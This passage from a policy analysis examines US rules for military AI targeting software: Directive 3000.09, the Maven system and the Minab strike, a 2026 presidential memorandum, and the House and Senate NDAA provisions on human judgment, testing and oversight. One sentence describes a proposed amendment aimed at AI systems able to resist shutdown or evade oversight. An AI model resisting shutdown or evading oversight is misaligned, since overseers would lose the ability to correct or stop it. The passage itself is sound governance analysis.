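The directive lists seven exclusions, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The exclusion for non-weapons seems to have been new in 2023, because it is missing from the older list reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The policy had always been about weapon systems, so the new exclusion probably stated what officials already assumed.

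Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the directive excludes cyber systems because several other policies govern them and the department saw no need to add them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive may leave out planning software for a similar reason.

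The Maven Smart System does not release weapons, so on an ordinary reading it is not a weapon system, and the directive does not require any senior official to approve it.

Even if the department decided to treat Maven as part of a weapon system, it would be exempt from the senior review as long as people choose the targets. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and its definition of them expressly allows software to identify potential targets and bring them to an operator's attention. An operator who accepts a suggestion after a few seconds counts as having selected the target, and the directive has no test for whether that was a real choice.

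Reclassifying Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would still have practical effects, because it would have to meet the directive's other requirements. The military would have to test the software under realistic conditions, make its data sources auditable and train users in its limitations. The controls would have to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. After the Minab strike, it emerged that some staff and the supplier had different ideas of what Maven was supposed to check. The directive's rules on controls and training are meant to prevent that sort of misunderstanding, but they currently apply to guided missiles and not to the software that suggests their targets.

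The harm at Minab was also close to what the directive is meant to prevent. Its stated purpose includes reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. No one has suggested that US commanders meant to kill schoolchildren. But the directive is concerned with failures in weapons, and the missiles apparently went where officers had sent them.

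Other rules, including the law of war, do apply to planning software. The AI principles adopted by the Secretary of Defense in 2020 are also worded to cover the department's AI capabilities generally. The "traceable" principle, for example, calls for auditable methods and data sources. But these standards are broad and lack the directive's named officials and two points of approval. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service.

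Just Security notes that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected systems rather than in any one weapon, and that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit in the directive's categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further, arguing for treating the software-driven kill chain as "a weapon system in its own right".

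That proposal would apply scrutiny where many of the decisions are now made, but it would be difficult to carry out. Weather forecasts, maps and fuel schedules all feed into a strike plan, and three of the department's most senior officials can't review every program that handles them. A targeting platform that changes every few weeks could be under review almost permanently. A lighter process for planning software, requiring testing and clear responsibility but not senior approval of each version, would avoid much of this. The House committee's proposal to extend the directive to such software would allow the department to design one.

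### What the department already has to tell Congress

Congress has so far let the department decide what the directive says and has focused on finding out what the department does with it. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer lists three reporting requirements, each from a different year's NDAA.

*FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) requires the Secretary of Defense to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09, explaining what changed and why.

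A year later Congress required an annual report in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The department must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those they did not approve, those that have received a waiver and those under review. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. If the department has complied, the committees should now know whether any weapon has been through the senior review, but the public may not because the law allows a classified annex.

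Congress added the latest duty in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, which requires the department to give written notice within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the department expects the waiver to last. This duty is now a permanent part of the US Code. The same section added legal reviews to the annual report.

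All three duties apply after the department has acted, so a committee that objects to a waiver can hold a hearing, cut funding or change the law, but the weapon may already be in use. The rules on waivers and annual reports cover any successor to Directive 3000.09, while the 2023 rule on briefings mentions only modifications to the directive itself. The department could therefore cancel the directive, issue a new one under another number and argue that it owed no briefing.

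None of the three duties covers software that only recommends targets. They would not require the department to tell Congress if it changed how Maven ranks targets or let Maven start work that analysts used to start.

### The June 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) sets out in full. The memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

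The memorandum does not specify what the update should change. It requires only that the update "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. Officials could cite that policy to justify either a shorter review or a stricter one. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a review by three senior officials could easily count as one. But it also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with rigorous testing.

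The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For a strike, that is a weaker safeguard than judgment beforehand, because no one can correct a missile's effects after it has landed. But the memorandum contains no instruction to drop the department's human-judgment rule, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which leaves authority with people.

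Readers of the memorandum have disagreed about how big a change to expect. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says it could "herald a major change" in policy on autonomous warfare. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite, although the order calls only for "an update". Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully codify the human role in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, pointed out that any policy on this technology might be outdated six months later. That is a fair argument for yearly reviews, though frequent changes also give Congress less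 time to examine each one.

Rules for planning software may appear somewhere other than the new version of the directive. The memorandum separately ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and a classified annex. Either could cover targeting tools.

In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned that weakening the safeguards or rushing the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that after an accident with an autonomous weapon, allies might stop letting the US station troops in their territory or fly over it. US forces depend on that permission, so an enemy would have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the military had fielded too quickly.

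Gallego asked six questions in the letter and requested answers by 26 June. Two went beyond the directive's current scope. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and what staff and resources the department had assigned to reducing civilian harm from those systems. The others dealt with enemy manipulation, harm to civilians in host countries and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week, and no reply has since become public.

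There is no public evidence that the department has issued the update. Just Security reported that it was still pending in late July, and no new text had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a version without releasing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can tell whether a newer one changes the senior review or covers planning software. If the department issued the update on 3 September, the law required it to brief the defence committees by 3 October, but the law does not require it to tell the public.

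## What would the House provision require of planning and targeting software?

The House proposal is about four pages long and mostly lists topics that a new Department of Defense policy must deal with. It is section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft that the committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat released together in May 2026.

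Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Defense would have to update the department's policies on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 already covers. The update would also have to cover AI-enabled systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The Secretary would have to revise the directive itself, but could put the rules for planning software in a separate document. In that case, the existing duty to tell Congress about waivers under the directive would not apply to waivers of those rules.

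### Which software would count?

A system needs to match only one of the three verbs, and "support" is the widest. A program that summarises intercepted signals for officers planning a strike supports their decision even if it recommends nothing. The word "materially" limits only "influence", so it excludes few minor tools. It is also unclear how anyone would measure material influence.

Section 1513 also covers only AI-enabled systems, but it doesn't define AI, so the department would have to decide whether the older computer models for weaponeering count. The decision must be an operational one connected with the use of force, which excludes payroll software and probably most maintenance software.

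The word "intended" may cause the most trouble, because an officer can ask a general-purpose chatbot to draft a strike plan even if the department never meant the chatbot for that job. The section then lists systems "used for" four named purposes, which suggests that actual use matters, but it lists them only as examples of systems intended for such decisions. The department could avoid the problem by approving particular uses as well as products.

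The four named uses cover most of the targeting cycle. Operational planning is the broadest, because it can mean designing a whole campaign or scheduling one day's strikes. Target development and weaponeering belong to phases 2 and 3 of the cycle. An engagement recommendation comes just before the attack, for example when software detects a radar truck in a wood and proposes that a particular aircraft strike it now. Any reasonable reading of the provision would include the Maven Smart System, since it produces a ranked list of possible targets.

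The list does not include estimates of civilian harm, legal checks or damage assessment, but it is not exhaustive, so software for those jobs could still fall under the section's general wording. Data is a more serious gap, because an ordinary database of intelligence records is not an AI system, even if an outdated record in it leads to a mistake like the one at Minab. The new policy would address such errors only if it included rules about the data that AI systems use.

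### The eight parts of the policy

The policy would need eight elements. The examples in the right-hand column are invented, and section 1513 requires none of them.

| The policy must include | What this might mean for software that nominates targets |
|---|---|
| Criteria for categorising systems by factors such as mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences | A tool that ranks buildings in a city is in a higher-risk category than one that schedules refuelling aircraft |
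| Requirements for approval, validation, oversight and authorised use in each category | A senior officer approves the tool for use against air defences but not against targets in towns |
| Requirements for operator intervention, overrides and resilience | Analysts can reject any nomination, and they can keep working if the tool fails |
| Requirements for auditability, traceability and accountability | A log shows the data and model version behind each nomination, and who accepted it |
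| Criteria and procedures for fielding systems rapidly after material changes | A new model enters service once it passes a fixed set of tests |
| Safeguards and notifications for conditional or temporary use | A command may use the tool for 60 days before full approval if a second analyst checks every target |
| Testing, evaluation and training in proportion to the risk | Analysts practise on cases in which the tool is wrong |
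| Processes and timelines for periodic review | Officials reconsider each approved tool, and each approved use of it, every year |

With such a log, the department could have determined whether its forces used AI in the 2024 strikes in Iraq. The log could also show which satellite picture the software used and how old the picture was, and at Minab that might have been enough to prompt another check. The log would not fully solve the problem Bryan Clark raised, of reconstructing how an AI system arrived at a plan.

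It is easy to build an override into planning software, because an analyst can delete a target from a list. It is much harder to give the analyst enough time and information to notice that the target is wrong. The section requires "realistic and combat-effective" rules on operator intervention but does not mention the time or information an operator would need.

The committee's summary and the bill differ on what the policy must provide for when a system changes. The summary says "rapid revalidation", which suggests testing the system again after an update. The bill calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after a material change to the software, models, data or operational context. The Secretary could require a quick retest before an update is fielded, and the separate requirements for validation and testing support that reading. But someone who wanted to field updates with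 very little retesting could also cite the bill's wording.

Other phrases leave similar room for interpretation. The rules on approval and temporary use must be "appropriate and operationally responsive", which an official could cite to argue for a lighter process. But testing and training must be "commensurate with mission risk and operational consequence", which is a good argument for strict rules on software that proposes targets near civilians.

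The element on temporary use covers cases in which the military puts a system into service conditionally. It requires notifications when that happens but does not specify whom the department must notify or how long temporary use may last.

### The timetable

If the President signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Secretary would have to send the congressional defence committees a progress report within 180 days, by late June 2027. The policy would be due by the end of December 2027. Within 30 days of finishing it, the Secretary would have to brief the committees on the changes, the reasons for them and any further powers or money the department needed. Reports on how the policy was working would follow at least twice a year until 31 December 2032.

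Those half-yearly reports may be the section's most useful requirement. They would list the systems and uses the department had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. The existing annual report covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so the new reports would give Congress a regular account of planning software as well. But the department would not have to include tools still awaiting review, or publish the reports. By contrast, section 1501 of the same draft, on AI incidents, requires its annual reports to be unclassified, with an optional classified annex.

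*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), points out that one year is much longer than the 90 days President Trump's June memorandum gave the department to update Directive 3000.09, and that the House text has more detail about what the new policy must contain. The longer period is reasonable for planning software, since the department has no equivalent directive to amend. But section 1513 does not require the Secretary to suspend any current operation or programme while officials write the policy, so Maven could operate under the existing rules throughout 2027.

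### What changed in committee

The committee considered the draft on 4 June, voted 44 to 12 to send the bill to the full House and reported it on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Section 1513 of the draft became section 1524 of the reported bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, proposed two substantive additions to the provision. They appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of 65 amendments that the committee handled together. One required the policy to preserve "existing human command responsibility" for the use of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled systems. The committee's version, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, includes procedures to identify the people responsible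 for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating such use of force".

The word "existing" limits what the amendment adds. US law already makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions, so the amendment protects that rule and requires a way to identify the people responsible. Knowing who authorised a strike helps after a mistake, but the error may have happened long before the authorisation, as it reportedly did at Minab.

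Jacobs's other amendment required training to reduce overconfidence in AI systems. This responds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The training requirement should be in the reported bill, which contains several other items from the same package. One of them is a pilot programme from Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, on technology to verify who authorised a consequential action. That could make it easier to identify the responsible commander, but it wouldn't show that the person had considered the target carefully.

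The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) shows that the House used the armed services committee's text as the basis for debate in July. The House passed the amended bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The narrow margin is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the House had also arranged to attach an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. The provision still needed the Senate's agreement.

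### What the Secretary would still decide

Section 1513 does not ban any kind of software or any use of it. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026). Unlike Section 1513, it singled out advanced AI systems that the Secretary had found to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control", including any that had shown they could resist shutdown or evade oversight.

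Section 1513 also sets no minimum level of human involvement. In the original draft, human involvement is one factor for sorting systems into categories, alongside mission, autonomy and consequences. Under section 1513, the department could require two analysts to check every target nomination from a high-risk tool, or let one officer approve a hundred nominations at once. The law of war would apply either way.

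The section doesn't protect Directive 3000.09's rule on human judgment either, and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the committee's draft. The Secretary could therefore weaken the rule when revising the directive without breaching section 1513. Jacobs's amendment would preserve command responsibility, but a commander who gives a strike very little thought can still be legally responsible for it.

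The Secretary would also choose the categories, and much of the policy's effect would depend on them. If the Secretary put most targeting tools in a low-risk category because a person approves each strike, the policy could contain all eight elements and change very little. If the categories were based mainly on how much harm an error could cause, Maven would probably face strict testing.

Congress has some reason to leave these choices to the department, because a statute with detailed technical standards could be out of date within months. Basumallik and colleagues accept that argument when discussing an AI assessment law from the previous year, but object that Congress left important terms undefined, which makes progress hard to judge. Their criticism applies here too. A committee can easily check whether the department has written rules on "traceability", but it can't easily judge whether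 those rules are good enough without an agreed standard.

Section 1513 has no penalty for missing the deadline. Another part of the House bill limits travel money for the Secretary's office until the department submits a certain assessment. Congress could have used similar pressure here and had reason to consider it, since the department has not publicly issued the directive update that was due in September.

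### New models within 30 days

Section 1512, immediately before section 1513 in the draft, instead prioritises deploying new AI models quickly. It would direct the department's chief digital and AI officer to set up a system for this, with the goal of making models available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The committee later renumbered section 1512 as section 1523.

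The officer would create standard procedures for bringing in suppliers and models, test the models' security and make them available at several classification levels. Officials could reuse paperwork from earlier approvals to save time. A registry would track each model's versions, performance and security status. The officer would also measure how long each stage took and report to Congress every year from fiscal year 2027 to 2030 on progress towards the 30-day objective.

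The department can follow both sections, because thirty days is an objective rather than a deadline and section 1512 requires the system to comply with all applicable rules on testing. The department could release a new model for office work within a month but keep it out of targeting until it had passed further tests. However, neither section in the committee's draft explicitly requires the department to separate the two uses.

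It is also unclear whether Maven would count as one of the shared platforms. Section 1512 defines these as centrally managed platforms that provide AI across several parts of the department, "rather than for a single program, system, or mission application". Maven's wide use across the commands suggests it qualifies, but the department could regard it as an application for a particular mission. Even if Maven doesn't qualify, officers could use a newly approved model on another platform to draft a strike plan.

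### Can testing keep up?

Whether a month is long enough depends on what the department wants to know. Security testers might look for ways to trick a model or steal data through it. Before using the model to nominate targets, the department also needs to know how often the model misidentifies a civilian site as military, and how often analysts miss the error.

Suppose testers give analysts and a new model a set of realistic cases and count the wrong targets that get past both. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a test with no failures would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But a 1% failure rate would mean 20 wrong targets among the 2,000 that the military said it struck with AI's help in four days of the Iran war.

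The testers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Software alone might get through those in hours, but if each case also took an analyst 15 minutes, the test would need 750 hours of work, or about 19 analysts for a 40-hour week. That is manageable for a system as important as Maven, and the test would fit within 30 days if someone had already prepared the cases.

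Good test cases are harder to get than analysts' time. The calculation assumes that the test resembles the next war, but an enemy may use new decoys, or a former barracks may have become a school. A more fluent model may also lead analysts to check its output less, so testers can't simply reuse their results on how people worked with the old one. Testers could save time by running both models on the same material and concentrating on the cases where they disagree. They would still need to check a sample of the cases where the models agree, because both may make the same mistake.

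The department is also still building its general method for assessing AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* requires it to set up a team to develop a standard framework by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this is too slow, because companies release new frontier models many times a year. If the department met the 30-day objective, it might replace the model inside a major system several times before the first assessment was due.

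That law defines a "major" system as one that at least 500 people in the department use each year. Maven easily qualifies, but a specialised targeting tool with 40 users would not, even if its mistakes could kill people. Section 1513 has no such threshold and would cover both.

Tests before deployment will miss some failures, so the department also needs to learn from mistakes in use. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee draft would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, and would protect people who report them in good faith. For some incidents, the department would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place "before continued operational use". The draft goes no further towards requiring the department to take a faulty targeting tool out of service.

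Another Jacobs amendment in the package would require the programme to record failures in how people and AI work together, including "inappropriate reliance on AI outputs". The department would then have to treat overreliance of the kind reported before the Minab strike as an AI incident, even if the software had worked as its supplier intended.

The committee also wants the department to use more AI in planning. In the report language accompanying its draft, it supports Project Thunderforge, which aims to use AI agents in military planning and simulation. It orders an evaluation by 1 March 2027 of the speed and quality of planning, whether the agents find "non-obvious strategies" and how the department intends to expand the project. The policy required by section 1513 could come more than nine months after that date, so the department may start expanding Thunderforge before it has written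 the policy.

### Would the controls slow down useful tools?

Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change". It would be a big change in scope, because the department would need specific rules for many tools that the directive leaves out. The effect on people who use Maven would depend on the Secretary's choices.

Bill Bender wants the department and Congress to work out a measured approach together, so that unnecessary controls do not cause missed opportunities. He worries about restrictions that outlast their usefulness, which would be a serious problem if Congress wrote detailed ones into law. Under section 1513, the Secretary would write most of the restrictions and could relax them without a new statute, as long as the policy still covered the required elements. But a Secretary who cared mainly about speed could make them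 weak from the start.

In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Even someone who cares mostly about civilians has good reason to want fast approval. If a new model mistakes civilian buildings for military ones half as often as the old one does, analysts are left with the worse model for every month that approval takes, and in a war that delay could kill people.

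But the department can't know that the new model is better at this task until someone tests it on relevant cases. A model that scores higher on general benchmarks may still do worse on a rare kind of building or with poor satellite pictures. One bad update to a shared system could also affect every command that uses it, whereas a single analyst's mistake usually affects fewer targets.

Section 1513 already makes large allowances for speed by permitting conditional use, calling for fast procedures after updates and letting current programmes continue. The objection about delay therefore applies more to a badly run review process than to the section itself. A shortage of testers could cause long delays even under light rules, and the section provides no money or staff. If reviews did delay useful tools, the department could say so in its half-yearly reports, which must describe any significant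 effects on buying, funding and maintaining its systems.

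## What would the Senate provisions require?

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its standards for military AI into its bill, whereas the House committee told the Secretary of Defense to write a policy. The Senate committee considered its version of the NDAA in closed session on 9 and 10 June 2026 and approved it 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 14 July, a motion to start debate in the full Senate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026).

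The main provision is section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It would add a section to title 10 of the US Code, the permanent federal law on the armed forces, making it defence department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. A shorter companion, section 1653, would require regulations on human responsibility for the use of force.

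### Which software would it reach?

Section 1647 applies to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI capabilities "used in lethal targeting engagements". The AI has to support one of four activities:

- validating a target, which includes "verification of target identity and status";
- the decision to engage, made by an official with authority to release weapons;
- acquiring a target, which means locating, identifying and tracking it before an attack;
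- developing engagement parameters, such as the timing and geometry of the attack.

Suppose again that the military wants to strike an enemy radar on a hill. Software that checks whether the site is still a radar station or works out the angle and timing of the attack would count. Software that first spots the radar in satellite pictures, ranks it against other candidates or drafts the wider air campaign probably would not. The House text names operational planning and target development, so it would apply from much earlier in the targeting cycle.

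The Senate provisions would therefore partly cover the Maven Smart System. Its ranked list of possible targets comes before validation, but staff who rely on Maven to flag out-of-date target records are using it to verify a target's status. Some Central Command staff reportedly relied on it in this way before the strike on the school in Minab.

A list of exceptions makes even this coverage uncertain. It repeats several exclusions from Directive 3000.09, including "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, targeting software is not a weapon system, so the exception could release it from the rules on human judgment, design and review. The better reading is probably that the software stays covered, because the list describes its items as categories of autonomous weapon systems, and the clause on targeting AI would otherwise have almost no effect.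 Department lawyers could still argue that the software is exempt.

The exceptions are also broader than the directive's in one respect. The directive exempts a supervised gun that shoots down incoming missiles from the senior review, but not from the general rule on human judgment. Section 1647 would exempt it from the new statutory rule as well, although the directive would still apply.

### Human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility"

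The Secretary would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons. This legal duty would be stronger than the directive's central rule, which is that weapons be designed so that people can exercise judgment. As worded, though, the duty covers only weapons. For other AI capabilities, the same sentence requires only that personnel remain responsible for developing and using them.

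Section 1647 divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, based on the risk to human life or safety if an autonomous weapon fails. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. Neither level specifies what a person has to do, so "appropriate" is no more clearly defined than it is in the directive.

The levels for AI capabilities are a worse fit, because they do not mention human life. Software is Level 2 if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the software's mission. If a validation tool handled 2,000 targets correctly but wrongly approved one school as a target, someone could argue that it had performed its mission almost perfectly. The level matters because Level 2 systems must go through the full set of tests, while Level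 1 systems need only the relevant ones.

The committee also wants every covered system designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which it defines as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". The person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, to supervise or stop its use of force where the design makes that appropriate, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This is more specific than anything in the directive, but it requires only that people be able to exercise control, and a commander who could have stopped a strike but never looked at it would still have had that ability.

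### The design requirements

The design requirements formally cover both autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, but the committee wrote most of them with weapons in mind. All of them apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design".

**Supervision.** Operators must be able to supervise "the operation of the weapon system" during a mission. This requirement applies only to weapons. For a drone that hunts radars, supervision might require a video feed and a map of where the drone is searching.

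**Intervention or termination.** Commanders or operators must be able to step in and stop a weapon's use of force at any point in the mission. This requirement also covers only weapons, and the qualifier about design matters because a drone built to fly without a radio link cannot receive an order to stop. A separate requirement covers software and gives operators a way to disengage or deactivate deployed AI that shows unintended or illegal behaviour. Staff could switch off a tool that had started nominating clinics as targets, but they would first have to notice that it was doing so.

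**Fail-safes.** People must be able to take manual control when autonomous systems are "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". The wording suits drones better than planning software, though an enemy can also spoof the software, for instance with decoys that look like missile launchers from above. For software, manual control means analysts doing the work themselves. A related training rule would help by requiring regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets by hand.

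**Information for operators.** The system must give operators enough information about "weapon system status and decision logic" to understand and control it. The wording refers to weapons, but other parts of section 1647 set similar requirements for targeting software. Reviews before development and before fielding look at whether the software's design, interfaces and training let people exercise appropriate judgment. The department's testing office must also check that trained operators can easily understand the software's interfaces and know its limitations.

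**Records.** The system must keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are good enough for a post-engagement review. This requirement does not mention weapon systems, and it covers targeting software more clearly than the others do. A record might show that a tool confirmed the radar's location from a picture taken in March, and that an analyst accepted the result at 14:02. "Decision logic" will be harder to record for a large AI model, because its developers often can't say why it gave a particular answer.

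A final item requires systems to operate in line with US and international law, which already binds the people using them.

### Review, testing and incident reports

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would have to review each covered system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes this in its summary as putting the department's existing review into law. Most of the checks come from the directive, but the Senate text changes who carries them out. Section 1647 would require approval from one senior official each time, instead of the three required by the directive. That official would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Secretary could assign the review to someone else.

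For targeting software, any such review would be new. Before fielding a system, the department must have a way to notice changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could make it fail. This check is especially relevant to Minab, because walling off part of a naval base and turning it into a school is such a change. Other checks, such as whether a system will "complete engagements" within a set time and area, make little sense for software.

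A verification would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified. The department could argue that Maven with a new AI model is such a variant. It is also unclear whether tools already in use would need a review, because the text requires one for older systems approved or exempted under the directive's process, and Maven apparently never went through that process.

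The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the department's independent testing office, would have to make sure covered systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Arms Control Today points out that the department's latest budget request would cut this office's funding by two-thirds. With less money and a new class of software to test, the office would have to test slowly or superficially.

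A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses, much like the aviation safety systems on which it is modelled, which let pilots report mistakes. It would include cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. For example, if software proposed a clinic as a target and an analyst caught the mistake, the department would have to record it. The reports could show how often people catch errors.

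Section 1653 deals directly with automation bias. Within 180 days, the Secretary would have to issue regulations requiring exercises and training that assess this risk and test whether people can question or override a system's outputs. But these rules cover weapon systems with AI functions, so they would not apply to Maven. Section 1653 applies to planning only indirectly, through a general rule that decisions to use force must be attributable to human commanders and operators, whatever tools they used.

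### Nuclear weapons and people in the United States

Section 1647 would bar the Secretary from using AI for the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allowed it. It would also bar using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, except in lawful activities, which makes the ban much weaker than it looks. Because the section's requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and targeting AI, the department could also argue that the ban doesn't cover ordinary surveillance software.

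A third prohibition would cover lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgment. Autonomous weapons would remain legal, so the Bloomberg Law headline *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the ban. Its strictness would depend on how the department interprets "appropriate".

### Other sections that affect planning software

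Some less prominent parts of the bill would cover more of the planning process than section 1647 does. Section 1650 would require suppliers to attach clear source citations to whatever their AI produces for the department, including summaries and images. An officer reading a target summary could then see which report it came from, though the section would not require the source's date.

Section 1649 would order a study of how AI, expressly including decision support tools, affects military skills. Researchers would compare people working with and without AI and look for overreliance and "miscalibrated confidence in system outputs". The first report would be due a year after enactment, too late to shape the first rules.

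The committee also wants faster targeting. Section 1547 would require the department to send signals intelligence on enemy radars and other emitters directly to the units and systems that attack them. Within 120 days of enactment, the department would have to demonstrate a complete kill chain, which the bill defines as a "highly automated, long-range, rapid, and large-scale process".

### Where the text came from

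Most of section 1647 comes from S. 4707, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced on 8 June. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the defence budget. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text of the NDAA, so it had support from both parties.

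The Coons-Reed bill included the policy of maximising AI use from the start. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes AI adoption as an "urgent strategic imperative" and lists the two risk levels and the power to switch systems off. In the bill's announcement, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), the sponsors linked it to the department's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards, an apparent reference to Anthropic. A memo cited in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) indicated that human oversight and manual override would be needed "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The committee text has no such threshold. It describes itself as "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature", but it has no end date and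 does not assign anyone to decide when the technologies have matured.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 4 June. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from this bill, and the committee copied the bill's definition, design requirements and incident repository almost word for word. The committee strengthened one requirement by adding that people must be able to intervene "at all stages".

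The committee left out the toughest part of Kelly's bill, S. 4682. Under that bill, the military could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision until specialists had tried to jam and deceive it and the independent testing office had then certified it. Section 1647 instead gives the review to the under secretary for research and engineering, who has more reason than the testing office to want new technology in service. The committee also dropped Kelly's proposed civilian harm office and public testing standards.

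Kelly's amendment would stop the Secretary from abolishing the human-judgment standard by rewriting the directive, but the Secretary could still decide that very little judgment was appropriate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) were therefore only partly right to report, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that the amendment would effectively override President Trump's June memorandum by preventing the removal of people from the kill chain. Kelly voted against the whole bill, citing its cost and the war with Iran.

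Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June 2026. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes it as an attempt to limit AI in lethal strikes. The bill applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", so it covers target recommendations only when the AI is part of a weapon system. Its rule on records is nearly identical to the committee's, although Arms Control Today names only the Coons-Reed and Kelly bills as the committee's sources.

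Schiff's bill is stricter in two main ways. It would require a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI had contributed. It would also forbid an unmanned weapon that had lost communications from attacking any target an operator had not already selected. If an enemy jammed the radar-hunting drone, the drone could not attack a radar it had newly discovered. That would prevent some mistakes but also give the enemy an easy way to protect its radars.

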